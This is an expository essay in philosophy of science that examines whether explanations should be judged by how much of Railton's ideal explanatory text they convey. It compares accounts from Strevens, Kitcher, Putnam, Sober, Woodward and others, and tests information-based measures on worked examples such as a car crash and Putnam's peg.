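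However, the realist needs less than a complete text. For Dick to be wrong, there has to be a fact about whether smoking contributed to the cancer, but not an account of every other cause, mechanism and law at every level. So the possibility of error supports objective relevance but does little to show that we need a complete explanation.

### Understanding and the act of explaining

An objection to Hempel's reply about the ink bottle was that an argument unknown to both speaker and listener can't give the listener understanding. The objection seems to apply even more strongly to Railton's text, which nobody could ever read. Railton can answer that a listener gains understanding from the information she receives, and that the text only measures how much she has received.

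But an explanation can convey more of the ideal text without giving the listener more understanding. A textbook treatment of alpha decay conveys much more of the text than the remark that uranium is unstable, yet someone who knows no quantum theory may understand more from the remark. Railton's definition avoids this problem by assuming that we know all the terms in the text, but real listeners may not. Skow (2018) defends theories like Railton's by saying that they are meant only to define what counts as an answer to a why-question, not what it takes to perform the act of explaining. This limit is reasonable, but a doctor or teacher can't use a theory that keeps to it to decide which explanation to give.

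Peter Achinstein, in *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), argued that an account of explanation should begin with the act of explaining. On his view, to explain something is to say something with the intention of making it understandable, by letting the audience know a correct answer to a question. The words alone do not determine whether someone is explaining. A doctor who says "Bill ate spoiled meat" may be explaining Bill's stomach ache, while a friend who uses the same words may be criticising him. Achinstein therefore regards an explanation as a proposition together with a type of act, and he thinks its quality depends partly on the audience. His argument is persuasive about the concept of an explanation, but the doctor is still right only if the meat made Bill ill, as Craver would hold.

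Angela Potochnik also puts communication first, but her reason is that almost any phenomenon has so many causes, in so many overlapping patterns, that an explanation has to focus on one pattern and neglect others. Which pattern gives understanding depends on what the researchers want to know. For example, an ecologist may explain the large beaks of a finch population by the hard seeds on its island, and a geneticist by the variants of a few genes. Both explanations may be correct, and Railton could put both in his text. But if Potochnik is right, neither biologist would improve her explanation by adding the other's. This is a stronger objection to using the text as a standard than to the claim that it exists.

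An account of explanation that starts from the audience doesn't have to make explanation a matter of personal taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, who found evidence that people prefer explanations based on relationships that still hold when circumstances change. Philosophers with no interest in audiences have praised the same feature.

### Who defended the standards?

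In *How to Study Scientific Explanation?*, Weber, De Vreese and Van Bouwel (2016) accuse the main theorists, Hempel, Kitcher and Salmon, of failing to defend their claims. Each defined a precise concept of explanation and claimed that it describes the understanding scientists seek, but they say none of the three collected evidence about what scientists want. Hempel and Kitcher also claimed that scientists *ought* to seek explanations of their preferred kind. Hempel preferred explanations that show the event was to be expected, given the laws of nature, and Kitcher preferred those that unify many facts under a few patterns of argument. According to Weber and colleagues, neither argued for his norm.

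On the flagpole, for instance, Hempel's view implies that scientists would find the two derivations equally interesting, while Kitcher's implies that they would prefer the one that starts from the pole, but neither philosopher asked any scientists. Weber and colleagues recommend making smaller claims, limited to particular research contexts, and defending them by what people want the explanation for. Someone investigating a disaster, for example, may want to prevent another one or to decide who was responsible, and these aims may call for different explanations. Weber and colleagues distinguish their approach from van Fraassen's theory, which they think is vague because it still tries to say what all explanations have in common.

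The demand for surveys seems excessive, since we already know that engineers don't explain the heights of flagpoles by their shadows. A philosopher might also reply that they are only analysing the concept of explanation, not telling scientists what to want. But someone who judges explanations by how much of the ideal text they convey can't give that reply, because they are recommending explanations that convey more of it and need a reason for doing so.

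### Explanation as help for a listener

In *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation* (2025), Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard model an explanation as good to the extent that it helps the listener achieve his goals. This standard doesn't require a complete text.

In their example, a house with a thatched roof has burned down after a dry spell. Bob knows about the roof and the drought but doesn't know which of them causes fires. He considers four possibilities equally likely: only thatch causes fires, only drought does, a fire needs both, or either is enough. In fact, a fire needs both. A speaker can tell him that the house burned because the roof was thatched, or that it burned because of the drought. Both statements are true, and each rules out one possibility, which raises the probability of the correct one from 1/4 to 1/3, so they are equally informative about how the fire came about.

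But Bob has a thatched roof too and is wondering whether to replace it. Replacing it scores 0. Leaving it scores 1 if only drought causes fires and −1 otherwise. If he hears about the thatch, leaving it has an expected score of −1. If he hears about the drought, the expected score is (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or −1/3, so the mistake looks less serious. The model assumes that people tend to choose the option with the higher expected score, but not always. If we set its rationality parameter to 1 and assume he takes the words literally, he leaves the thatch in place with probability 0.27 after hearing about the roof, 0.42 after hearing about the drought, and 0.38 with no explanation. So a true and informative explanation can leave him slightly worse off than no explanation would.

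Often the speaker doesn't know what the listener will have to decide. Harding and colleagues model these cases with a "manipulation game", in which the listener tries to change the outcome by changing one cause. Suppose that 10 per cent of houses have thatched roofs and that there is a drought 80 per cent of the time. If a fire needs both, changing the roof makes a difference whenever there is a drought (0.8), but changing the drought makes a difference only when the roof is thatched (0.1), so the speaker should mention the roof, the rarer cause. If either alone is enough, changing the roof makes a difference only when there is no drought (0.2), and changing the drought makes a difference whenever the roof isn't thatched (0.9), so the speaker should mention the drought. In experiments, people likewise tend to cite the unusual cause when an outcome needs both causes and the usual one when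 either is enough.

Relevance in the model does not depend on the listener. "Because the roof was thatched" is true only if the thatch contributed to the fire, and Harding and colleagues say that almost any existing account of such causes would work. The listener's goals affect only which true answer is best. The model can therefore rank two explanations that convey equal amounts of information about the causes, whereas Railton's measure would apparently have to treat them as equal. But this ranking requires the listener to have a decision to make. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that people also ask why-questions when they will never face a concrete decision, for example in scientific inquiry, and that extending the model to these cases will take further philosophical work.

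## The view that what makes an explanation good decides what the ideal contains

Harding and colleagues rank two equally informative explanations by what the listener needs. Other philosophers think one explanation can be better than another regardless of who is listening. They keep an objective ideal, but define it as the explanation that ranks highest on some virtue, such as relevance or unifying power.

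### Putnam's peg

A wooden board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one. Hilary Putnam, who made the example famous in 1975, thought the explanation was geometrical. The peg fits the square hole because its sides are shorter than the hole's. It doesn't fit the round hole because the diagonal of its face is 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, which is longer than the hole's diameter. The peg and the board also have to be rigid, since a rubber peg might squeeze through.

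We could instead describe every atom in the peg and the board and deduce from the laws of physics that the peg gets stuck. Putnam didn't mind whether people called this a terrible explanation or no explanation at all. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, reports that Putnam considered a more general explanation objectively better because science looks for laws. The geometrical explanation holds for pegs of oak, steel or ice, and for any side length between about 0.71 inches and one inch, while the atomic description fits only this peg at this moment.

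Railton's ideal explanatory text contains both descriptions, since it includes whatever the peg's shape depends on. But the atomic description conveys far more of the text, so it should be the better explanation if we judge explanations by how much of the text they convey.

### Removing whatever the event did not need

Michael Strevens turned a preference like Putnam's into a procedure in his book *Depth* (2008). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he starts from the causal influences found in fundamental physics and leaves open which theory of causation describes them best. Premises *causally entail* an event if they logically entail that it occurs and the deduction follows the influences that produced it, from causes to effects. We then remove every premise the entailment doesn't need and make the rest as unspecific as possible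 while preserving it.

Suppose that a stone breaks a window, and that ordinary glass up to 4 millimetres thick always breaks when a stone hits it with a momentum of at least 2 kilogram-metres per second.

| Premise | Does the entailment need it? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The stone was grey. | No | Nothing |
| The moon pulled on the stone as it flew. | No | Nothing |
| The stone hit the pane with a momentum of 6. | Yes, but not the exact figure | A stone hit the pane with a momentum of at least 2. |
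| The pane was ordinary glass, 3 millimetres thick. | Yes, but not the exact figure | The pane was ordinary glass, at most 4 millimetres thick. |

The law and the two weakened premises still entail that the window broke. Strevens calls the result of this procedure an explanatory kernel. According to a review of *Depth* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he holds that only such kernels explain an event completely. Unlike Railton's text, which is complete because it leaves nothing out, a kernel is complete because nothing more can be removed from it.

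The procedure handles several cases that troubled earlier theories. It removes the blue chalk from the explanation of the pool shot, because the eight ball's path follows from the momentum alone. It rules out the deduction of a flagpole's height from its shadow, because that deduction runs from effect to cause. It also explains why false statements in a model can be harmless. A physicist who treats the moon's pull as zero says something false, but only about a factor that made no difference, and readers who know the convention learn that they can ignore the moon.

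What the kernel contains depends on how precisely we state the explanandum. If we ask why the window broke into exactly these pieces, the momentum of 6 and the point of impact have to stay in the kernel. But once we have stated the explanandum, the listener's interests don't affect what the procedure removes.

### Where to stop

If we could weaken premises without limit, the procedure would go too far. Sonic booms can also break windows, so we could replace the premise about the stone with "either a stone hit the pane with a momentum of at least 2, or a strong enough sonic boom reached it". The new premise is less specific and, given the right laws, still entails that the window broke. We could go on to add footballs, gas explosions and other causes until the premise stated only that one of the many things that break windows had happened. We would then learn almost nothing from it about why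 this window broke.

Strevens prevents this by requiring premises to be *cohesive*. The processes that could make a premise true must be neighbours in terms of fundamental physics. Stones that arrive with momenta of 2, 3 and 6 differ only in degree, but a stone's impact and a sonic boom are very different physical processes. The best model therefore has the best combination of generality, cohesion and accuracy.

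It is hard to say which processes are neighbours. Strevens counts wings made of different materials and with different flexibility as close enough for one explanation of lift. But suppose Billy's rock shatters a bottle just before Suzy's rock, which has the same mass and speed, reaches the same spot. According to the encyclopedia entry, Strevens has to say that the two throws are not neighbours. Otherwise the premise could be weakened to "Billy's rock or Suzy's rock hit the bottle", and Suzy's throw would count as a cause. Neither judgement is obviously wrong, but it is not clear what rule produces both.

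Cohesion also affects explanations that scientists value. Ecologists use the Lotka-Volterra equations to explain why populations of predators and prey rise and fall in cycles. When prey are plentiful, predators multiply and prey become scarce, and the predators then starve until the prey recover. The equations apply to lions and zebras as well as to spiders and flies, which have little in common physically. Strevens replies that ecologists take for granted how the animals eat and breed, and explain only what follows. He calls such background assumptions a *framework*. On his view, the explanation is acceptable within its framework, but not very deep on its own. Angela Potochnik objects that the ecologists who use the equations don't seem to find them shallow.

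### The most conclusions from the fewest patterns

Philip Kitcher's ideal starts from unifying power. Friedman had proposed in 1974 that science gives understanding by reducing the number of independent assumptions we have to accept. Salmon describes a problem with counting assumptions: we could apparently divide almost any law into several. Newton's law of gravitation looks like a single assumption, but we can divide it into one law for pairs of very large bodies, one for a very large body and a small one, and one for pairs of small bodies. Each has its own evidence, respectively from the planets, falling apples and Henry Cavendish's laboratory experiment with lead balls.

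Kitcher therefore counted patterns of argument instead. A pattern is a derivation with blanks, plus instructions for filling them in. Newton's pattern begins "The force on ___ is ___", adds that force equals mass times acceleration, and ends with the body's position at some time. The instructions are to put the name of a body in the first blank and a formula for the force in the second. The same pattern covers Mars, a falling stone and a pendulum.

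A system of derivations unifies our knowledge better if it has more conclusions, uses fewer patterns, and uses more *stringent* patterns, meaning ones that are harder to fill in. Without the stringency criterion, the best system could use the single pattern "God wanted ___ to happen, and whatever God wants happens", which accounts for every event because anything can go in the blank. The ideal explanation of a fact is its derivation within the system that does best on these three measures.

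In the case of John Jones and his pills, the pattern that derives a man's failure to become pregnant from his being male covers all men, while the one that also mentions pills covers only those who take them. Adding the second gives us one more pattern but no new conclusions. The flagpole case is similar. We can derive a thing's size from how people made it or how it grew, even in the dark, but we can derive it from a shadow only if the thing casts one.

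Mars is a harder case for the unification view. Newton's laws let us calculate Mars's January position from its December position. This backward derivation uses the same pattern as a prediction, so unifying power gives no clear reason to reject it, yet the December position doesn't explain the January one. Strevens can reject the derivation because it runs against the direction of causal influence. Kitcher can't appeal to causes in the same way, because he wants to derive the notion of cause from that of explanation.

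Kitcher's reason for not starting from causes comes partly from mathematics. *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* discusses the theory of finite groups. A group is a set with a kind of multiplication in which multiplying by an element 1 leaves everything unchanged, and each element has an inverse that multiplies with it to give 1. It follows that division, where possible, has only one answer. If the set is finite, we can also deduce the existence of the 1 and the inverses from the uniqueness of division. Both deductions are valid, but mathematicians treat the 1 and the inverses as more basic.

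Kitcher sees the same asymmetry here as between the pole and its shadow, although nothing in a group causes anything. He suggests that the preferred derivation is the one that generalizes further. The deduction from inverses to unique division still works for infinite sets, but the reverse fails. Among the positive whole numbers, for example, 6 divided by 2 can only be 3, but 2 has no inverse because no whole number multiplied by it gives 1. If Kitcher is right, a complete causal history can't be the ideal for every kind of explanation, and generality sometimes makes one derivation better than another, as causes do elsewhere.

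### Why the virtue has to come first

Neither ideal depends on what anyone finds satisfying. It is a matter of fact whether a set of premises entails that a window broke, or whether one system has fewer patterns than another. Kitcher's ideal does depend on accepted beliefs, but for him the correct explanations are those that would remain if science developed rationally without end, not those we accept today.

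But we can't find either ideal until we say what makes an explanation good. The full record of physical influences on the window includes the moon and the colour of the stone. Strevens reaches the kernel only by deciding that an explanation should contain only what the event needed and should be cohesive. The less someone cared about cohesion, the more general the premise they would stop at.

The same is true of Kitcher's account. Suppose one system derives 100 conclusions from two patterns, another derives 110 from three, and all the patterns are equally stringent. Kitcher deliberately gives no rule for weighing the extra conclusions against the extra pattern. Until we choose a rule, there may be no fact about which derivation of a given conclusion is ideal.

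Kitcher combines this with Railton's view that everyday explanations give information about ideal ones. He also says the central task of a theory of explanation is to characterize the genuine relations of relevance. So although he accepts that there are ideal answers, he thinks we have to work out what relevance is to say what they contain.

### Can an explanation contain too much?

Sober thinks Putnam confused two faults, since there is "a difference between explaining too much and not explaining at all". Saying that the peg got stuck because it was green would be a mistake, because the colour had no effect, whereas describing the atoms would tell us more than we wanted to know.

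A defender of Putnam might reply that the atoms and the colour fail the same test. If the atoms had been different but the dimensions the same, the peg would still have got stuck, just as it would have if it had been red. Sober answers that we should then apply the test to the dimensions too, and ask what would have happened if they had been different while every atom stayed where it was. But that is impossible, because the atoms fix the dimensions. On Robert Stalnaker's and David Lewis's theories of such conditionals, anything follows trivially from an impossible supposition, so it is true both that the peg would still have got stuck and that it wouldn't. We therefore can't use the test to show that the dimensions were relevant to the peg's getting stuck and the atoms weren't.

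Sober also draws an analogy with smoking. To find out why smoking causes cancer, scientists look for the harmful substances in smoke. Even if these differ between cigarettes, the chemistry is still relevant to why a particular smoker fell ill. In response to Putnam's appeal to laws, Sober points out that there are laws about atoms as well as pegs, so the search for laws doesn't favour one level over the other.

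Critics answer that each harmful substance makes a difference to only some cases of lung cancer, while smoking makes a difference to most. That is a good reason to cite smoking when we ask about smokers in general, but it doesn't contradict what Sober says about one smoker, whose illness the chemistry may well help to explain.

Sober's argument shows that the atomic description of the peg isn't false, or irrelevant as the colour is. It leaves open whether that description is any better than the geometrical one, since detail beyond what an explanation needs may be neither a mistake nor an improvement.

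### Is more information always better?

Bradley (2020), in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, makes the stronger claim that more information always improves an explanation. He divides an explanation into a *base*, which states the particular facts, and a *link*, which connects them to the outcome. In one of his examples, a conductor is annoyed because Bob coughed, but anyone's cough would have had the same effect. The link "If someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed" gives more information than "If Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed", because it covers more cases. In the base, however, "Bob coughed" gives more information than "Someone coughed", so the best explanation mentions Bob only there.

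For the peg, this means that the base should describe all the atoms, and the link should be that any rigid square peg with a diagonal of more than an inch gets stuck in a one-inch round hole. Putnam would then be right about the link but wrong about the base. This diagnosis shows that leaving something out of an explanation can make it *more* informative.

Bradley uses it against several other arguments for omitting detail. Stephen Yablo describes a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet card. Yablo holds that a cause should be no more specific than its effect requires, an idea known as *proportionality*, so the card's being red is a better candidate for the cause than its being scarlet. Bradley replies that this depends on the contrast. The card's being scarlet rather than turquoise explains why the pigeon pecked, but its being scarlet rather than maroon doesn't.

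Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit consider a sealed glass flask that cracks when the water in it boils. One particular molecule may have triggered the crack, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would. They call an explanation that cites the boiling a *program explanation*, because the boiling ensures, as a program might, that some lower-level cause will produce the effect. Bradley points out that the fact about one molecule is not more informative than the fact that the water was boiling, since the molecule might have been moving fast by chance. A fair comparison would use the positions and speeds of all the molecules, which would imply that the water was boiling.

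Bradley's view becomes much less plausible when the extra information is irrelevant. Socrates died because he drank hemlock. Bradley says that the explanation improves if we add that Socrates held the cup in his left hand. Someone might believe that a god called Dexter gives the antidote to anyone who drinks hemlock with their right hand. If she knows that Socrates was right-handed, she will wonder why Dexter didn't save him, and learning that he used his left hand answers her question. Bradley concludes that, given suitable background beliefs, anything can explain anything. On his view, adding to the base improves the explanation because a larger base can help people with a wider range of such beliefs.

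But there is no Dexter, and Socrates would have died whichever hand he used. The woman is puzzled because she has a false belief, and correcting it would help her understand his death better. Bradley's reasoning implies that mentioning John Jones's pills improves the explanation of why he didn't become pregnant, and mentioning the chalk improves the explanation of the pool shot. Bradley says that adding such details moves an explanation closer to the ideal explanatory text, but Railton's text leaves them out because the outcome didn't depend on them.

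### More relevant detail

Carl Craver and David Kaplan (2020) argue, more defensibly, that only more *relevant* detail makes an explanation better. Critics had read Craver as saying that any extra detail helps, partly because he called the original Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse a "mechanism sketch" on the grounds that it left out how the membrane's channels open and close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* record that he rejects this reading. He accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy and that scientists have good practical reasons for omitting details.

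According to Craver and Kaplan, we explain contrasts, such as why a peg got stuck instead of going through a hole. The complete explanation contains all and only the factors relevant to that contrast, and a model improves as it includes more of them, other things being equal. Mentioning the peg's colour never improves the explanation, because the colour is irrelevant to whether the peg gets stuck.

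The atoms are a less clear case. If we moved one atom by a tiny distance, the peg would still get stuck. If we planed enough atoms off the peg to make each side 0.7 inches long, the diagonal would be 0.99 inches and the peg would go through. Whether the complete explanation should list the atoms therefore depends on whether we judge their relevance by the difference they make together or by the difference each one's exact position makes.

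The encyclopedia entry raises a similar problem about gases. We can explain a gas's behaviour by its temperature and pressure, by the average motion of its molecules, or by the exact forces between them. Those who favour mechanistic explanations usually prefer an explanation by average motion to one by temperature and pressure alone, but they don't insist on the exact forces, even though these make some difference to the gas's behaviour. If "relevant" meant "makes a difference to any feature of the outcome", no explanation in biology or chemistry would be complete until it reached quantum mechanics. Stating a contrast helps, since the exact forces may affect the third decimal place of the pressure without affecting whether it doubled.

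James Woodward makes this more precise by noting that small-scale facts can make a difference to an outcome but stop mattering once we know some larger-scale fact. If we know that the peg is rigid and has a diagonal of 1.33 inches, we learn nothing more about whether it will fit from the positions of its atoms. For gases this holds only approximately. Woodward's condition explains how Sober can be right that the atoms produce the outcome and Putnam can be right that we don't need to mention them.

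### Does economics improve with more physics?

Woodward has also asked whether an explanation in economics gets better as it conveys more of the underlying physics. If the ideal is a text that includes detail down to the particles, it seems that adding physics should improve the explanation.

The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions the textbook explanation of why a monopoly charges more and produces less than competing firms would. Suppose each unit costs 20 dollars to make, and customers buy 100 − P units when the price is P dollars. Competition pushes the price down to the cost, so firms charge 20 dollars and sell 80 units. A monopolist chooses the price that gives the largest profit, (P − 20) × (100 − P). That price is 60 dollars, at which it sells 40 units for a profit of 1,600 dollars.

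The explanation also shows how the outcome would differ in other circumstances. If the cost rose to 30 dollars, the monopolist would charge 65. On Woodward's account, an explanation is better the more it shows about what its explanandum depends on. By this measure, we would improve the explanation by adding more economics or psychology, such as why customers buy less when the price rises or why no rival enters the market, but not by adding the speed of every atom in the customers' banknotes.

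Brad Weslake and Laura Franklin-Hall have objected that Woodward's measure favours physics. A complete physical description of the market would cover every possible change, including changes that economics can't describe, so we could use it to answer more questions about what would have happened. The objection has some force if we count all questions. But most changes to single particles would leave the price at 60 dollars, so most of these answers would be "no difference". And to answer our question with the physical description, someone would need to know some economics to tell which arrangements of particles amount to a rise in costs.

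The example counts against measuring an explanation by how much of the physics it conveys. It doesn't show that no physical account exists, or that physics could never improve an economic explanation. If the price of electricity rose because a cable overheated, the explanation should include some physics.

Putnam would say that the economic explanation is better because it is more general. Woodward disagrees. Suppose we have explained the behaviour of a circuit of nerve cells in one species and then find the same circuit in many others. The explanation now applies to more animals, but we have learned nothing more about what the original circuit's behaviour depends on. But Weslake thinks that thermodynamics can explain more deeply than a theory of molecules because it would also hold in imaginary worlds with different microphysics. Strevens would presumably say that if systems with such different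 microphysics really existed, an explanation that covered all of them would lack cohesion. Woodward, Weslake and Strevens all have objective standards, but these favour different explanations.

In *Depth*, a short essay on his book, Strevens (2011) notices the same tension in ordinary usage. We call an explanation deep when it goes far down towards physics, but also when it attributes an event to something very general and abstract. Salmon took seriously a suggestion by his graduate student Kenneth Gemes that philosophers stop looking for a single definition of explanation and instead list the virtues and judge theories on each. That would be a sensible way to compare explanations, but it would produce several rankings rather than one ideal.

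### Could selection be only presentation?

Railton could naturally reply that the ideal text contains the geometry as well as the atoms, and the economics as well as the physics. On this view, Putnam, Strevens and Woodward have described good ways to select from the text, and selection is a matter of presentation.

Salmon gives an example that supports this. A mother locks the brakes on a baby carriage and leaves it in a hall with a smooth floor. When she returns, the baby has moved the carriage by bouncing and rocking. Next time she leaves the brakes off, and the carriage hardly moves. We could explain this by adding up the forces between baby and carriage and showing that they cancel out. Or we could say that momentum is conserved, and that almost nothing outside pushes the carriage and baby sideways unless locked brakes connect them to the floor. Salmon thinks neither explanation is intrinsically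 better, and that we can read Railton's text from the bottom up, starting with mechanisms, or from the top down, starting with general principles.

To test whether selection is only presentation, we can imagine a reader with unlimited time and memory who is given the laws of physics and the positions of all the atoms in the peg and the board. She calculates that the peg gets stuck. By repeating the calculation for other arrangements of atoms, she eventually finds that every rigid square peg with a diagonal of more than an inch also gets stuck. In effect, she has carried out Strevens's procedure. She has learned a fact about pegs and holes, and she needed it to know what the outcome depended on, even though she could handle all the details.

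So leaving out the atoms may be only a matter of presentation, but the fact that the atoms could have been different is part of the explanation's content. Railton can accept this, because his ideal text already includes laws and their derivations and can include this fact too. It can also include the forces that keep wood rigid, which Putnam takes for granted and someone might reasonably ask about.

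Railton's ideal text doesn't make the fact about the peg's diagonal more important than a fact about one of the atoms. If both simply count as explanatory information, a long enough list of facts about atoms will convey more than Putnam's two sentences. Railton could give more weight to facts about what the outcome depended on, or to facts that cover many cases, but he would be using relevance or generality to decide how much each part of the text counts. He could instead say that the text defines only what counts as explanatory information, and use other standards to decide which information makes the better explanation. Then he can agree with Putnam about the peg, but he has to give up the idea that an explanation is better simply because it conveys more of the text.

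## Whether closeness to an ideal text can be measured

If an explanation is better the more it conveys of the ideal explanatory text, we need a way to tell how much it conveys. Railton's answer is explanatory information, which reduces uncertainty about what the text contains. He has no theory of it, but he says enough about what properties it should have for us to try it on a small case.

### Information as the ruling out of possibilities

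Railton describes information as "a kind of selection power over possibilities". An explanation rules out some of the many texts that could have been the true one. A statement therefore carries at least as much information as anything it implies. "The driver was drunk and the road was icy" carries at least as much as "the driver was drunk", which carries at least as much as "the driver was drunk or the road was icy". A logical truth carries none, because it rules nothing out.

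Claude Shannon's measure, which communications engineers use, also concerns reductions in uncertainty, but it applies to signals, and rarer signals carry more information. Railton could not use it because it does not take into account what the signals are about. "Son" and "male offspring" mean the same but may take different amounts of information to transmit. A television test pattern may take a great deal of information to transmit without the viewer learning anything from it.

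Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, measured the content of sentences instead. They start from p(s), the probability that a sentence s is true before any evidence comes in, and define two quantities:

- cont(s) = 1 − p(s)
- inf(s) = log₂(1/p(s))

If all the possibilities are equally probable, cont is the share of them that the sentence rules out. The unit of inf is the bit, and each bit halves the number of possibilities left. A sentence that is true in one of four equally probable cases has a cont of 0.75 and an inf of 2 bits. The inf values of independent sentences can be added to get their combined inf, but this doesn't work for cont. Two independent sentences with a probability of 1/2 each have a cont of 0.5 separately and 0.75 together.

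Railton knew this theory and thought that its logical probabilities bring "grave problems". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) describes some difficulties with the theory. Carnap and Bar-Hillel worked with a simple language that has a fixed, finite stock of predicates, whereas English sentences distinguish infinitely many possibilities. The theory also assigns infinite information to a contradiction, because a contradiction rules out every possibility. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result and said that a contradiction is "too informative to be true".

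Railton avoids this last result because he counts a statement as informative only so far as it helps us answer questions about the text *correctly*. But false statements can also help us do that. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, a caterer is preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. The caterer would do better with the false statement "There will be 201" than with the true statement "There will be between 100 and 200." Many scientific explanations are also false but informative. A calculation of the orbit of Mars that ignores the other planets is slightly false, yet it conveys much more than a vague truth about gravity. A measure of explanations would have to allow for informative false statements.

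### Eight facts about a crash

Suppose a car leaves the road at night, and the ideal text for the crash answers only eight yes/no questions, one for whether each of these factors helped cause it: failed brakes, ice, worn tyres, drink, fog, oil on the road, a phone call and a deer. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible texts. If the answers are independent and each is as likely to be yes as no, learning the true text provides 8 bits of information. In fact, the brakes were the main cause, the ice and tyres contributed, and the other five factors played no part.

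A mechanic says that the car crashed because its brakes failed. This leaves 128 of the 256 possible texts, so it conveys one bit. Someone else says that the number of "yes" answers is odd. This also leaves 128 texts and conveys one bit, but it explains nothing, because we still don't know whether any particular one of the eight factors contributed.

Anyone who already knew seven of the answers could use the remark about the odd number to work out the eighth. But Railton measures information for a reader who doesn't know the details of the text, and that reader learns the same amount from either statement.

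The brake failure is a single item in the text, and the odd number a combination of items, only because of how we wrote the text. We could replace the question about the brakes with "Is the number of contributing factors odd?" and keep the other seven. The new list also has 256 possible sets of answers, and each corresponds to exactly one set of answers to the old list. Now the odd number takes up one line, and we need all eight answers to work out whether the brakes contributed. Counting possibilities gives us no reason to prefer either list, or to call the odd number artificial. We prefer the original list because brake failure can cause a crash and an odd number can't, but that judgement of relevance doesn't come from the measure.

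The choice of list can also change which of two sensible explanations conveys more. Suppose the mechanic means that all four brakes failed, while a police officer says that the road was icy and the tyres were worn. On the original list, the officer conveys more. Splitting the question about the brakes into four, one for each wheel, gives 11 questions and, if all the answers are again treated as independent, 2,048 possible texts. On this list the mechanic conveys more, because the mechanic's explanation answers four questions and the officer's answers two.

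| Explanation | Eight questions | Eleven questions |
|---|---|---|
| All four brakes failed. | 128 texts left, 1 bit | 128 texts left, 4 bits |
| The road was icy and the tyres were worn. | 64 texts left, 2 bits | 512 texts left, 2 bits |

Nothing about the crash has changed, but the mechanic's explanation now conveys twice as much as the officer's.

Brakes don't fail independently, however. If all four depend on the same fluid and always fail together, the mechanic conveys one bit on either list. Accounting for this requires the real probabilities of different causes, which Railton's reader may not know. It also makes an explanation more informative just because the cause is rare. If ice contributes to one crash in two and oil to one in 1,024, naming the ice conveys 1 bit and naming the oil conveys 10, but oil doesn't explain one crash ten times as well as ice explains another.

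Philosophers who try to measure how close a theory is to the whole truth have had the same trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) gives an example in which the weather is either hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still. Suppose it is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of "cold, rainy and windy" makes one mistake, and "cold, dry and still" makes three. But we could describe the same weather by asking whether it is hot, whether "hot" and "rainy" have the same truth value, and whether "hot" and "windy" do. All three answers are yes. "Cold, rainy and windy" now gets all three wrong, and "cold, dry and still" gets only the first wrong. David Miller showed that measures of closeness to the truth depend on language in this way. Barnes, in *Truthlikeness, Translation, and Approximate Causal Explanation*, calls this a profound problem for the claim that scientific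 progress is objective.

### Informative statements that don't explain

Railton considered excluding trivial remarks, such as that the ideal text has more than 100 words, by requiring explanatory information to be about the text's content and not its form. He rejected this requirement because learning that a text is probabilistic, a fact about its form, can be explanatory. So he left the remark about length at the bottom of the scale.

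That is the right place for "more than 100 words", which rules out very few texts. But an exact word count would belong elsewhere if we went by information alone. If the 256 texts about the crash all had different lengths, the true text's word count would identify it and convey all 8 bits.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a more realistic problem, which bare correlations raise. If X and Y are correlated, then probably X causes Y, Y causes X, or they have a common cause. Suppose that these three possibilities and a fourth, that X and Y are unconnected, are initially equally probable. If the correlation rules out the fourth, it provides log₂(4/3) bits, or about 0.4 bits, of the 2 bits we need to know which is true. On Railton's view the correlation is therefore a partial explanation, although most people think a correlation doesn't explain anything by itself.

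Railton would accept some of this, since he says that a correlation between cotton fibre and lung disease can point to a cause. But the same reasoning covers any good evidence, so his definition doesn't separate an explanation from evidence for one. For example, a blood test taken after a crash may show that the driver had been drinking, and so give us a good deal of information about what belongs in the ideal text, but the test result is no part of why the car crashed.

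The encyclopedia entry also considers an event that has no causes and falls under no laws. Saying so conveys everything there is to know about the event's ideal text, so the statement is apparently as explanatory as any statement could be. In the crash example, eight "no" answers pick out one text in 256 and convey the full 8 bits. Part of this result is defensible, because a person who learns that an event had no cause has nothing more to find out about its causes. But a statement that nothing explains an event is not a perfect explanation of it. The measure tracks how little is left to learn, which is different from how well we can explain the event.

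In a footnote, Railton describes a problem he credits to Timothy McCarthy. It involves two true statements about the ideal text. One is a sketchy but correct description, and the other is an "either/or" statement whose first half describes the text in full and whose second half is vague and wrong. In the crash example, the sketchy description could be that the brakes, the ice and the tyres all contributed, which leaves 32 possible texts. The other statement could be that either the brakes, the ice and the tyres contributed and nothing else did, or the drink, the fog and the oil all did. This is true because its first half is true, and it leaves 33 possible texts, the correct one and 32 incorrect ones. The first statement conveys 3 bits and the second 2.96, but we learn something definite about what caused the crash only from the first. Railton suggests that the sketchy description seems more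 explanatory because it is more *about* the right text, and says that a theory of information would have to account for this.

### Many levels and infinite length

Railton's text for the spilt ink covers every level from everyday events to fundamental physics, and we have to measure them all on one scale. A simple count of facts would favour the lowest level, as it did for Putnam's peg. We could instead measure a text's information by the possibilities it rules out. But the stain supervenes on the ink's molecules, so it could not have been different unless they were. Once we have a complete description of the molecules, describing the stain rules out no further possibilities. By this measure, a text that covers every level contains no more information than its lowest level does alone.

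Under this measure, deductions similarly add no information, because the conclusion of a valid argument rules out no possibility that the premises leave open. If we already have Newton's laws and the starting position and speed of Mars, calculating its later position adds nothing. Yet derivations are central to Railton's ideal text. He says in another footnote that even a logical truth can contribute to an explanation if the explanation's organisation matches the structure of the ideal text, and that existing theories of information have no obvious way to include organisation.

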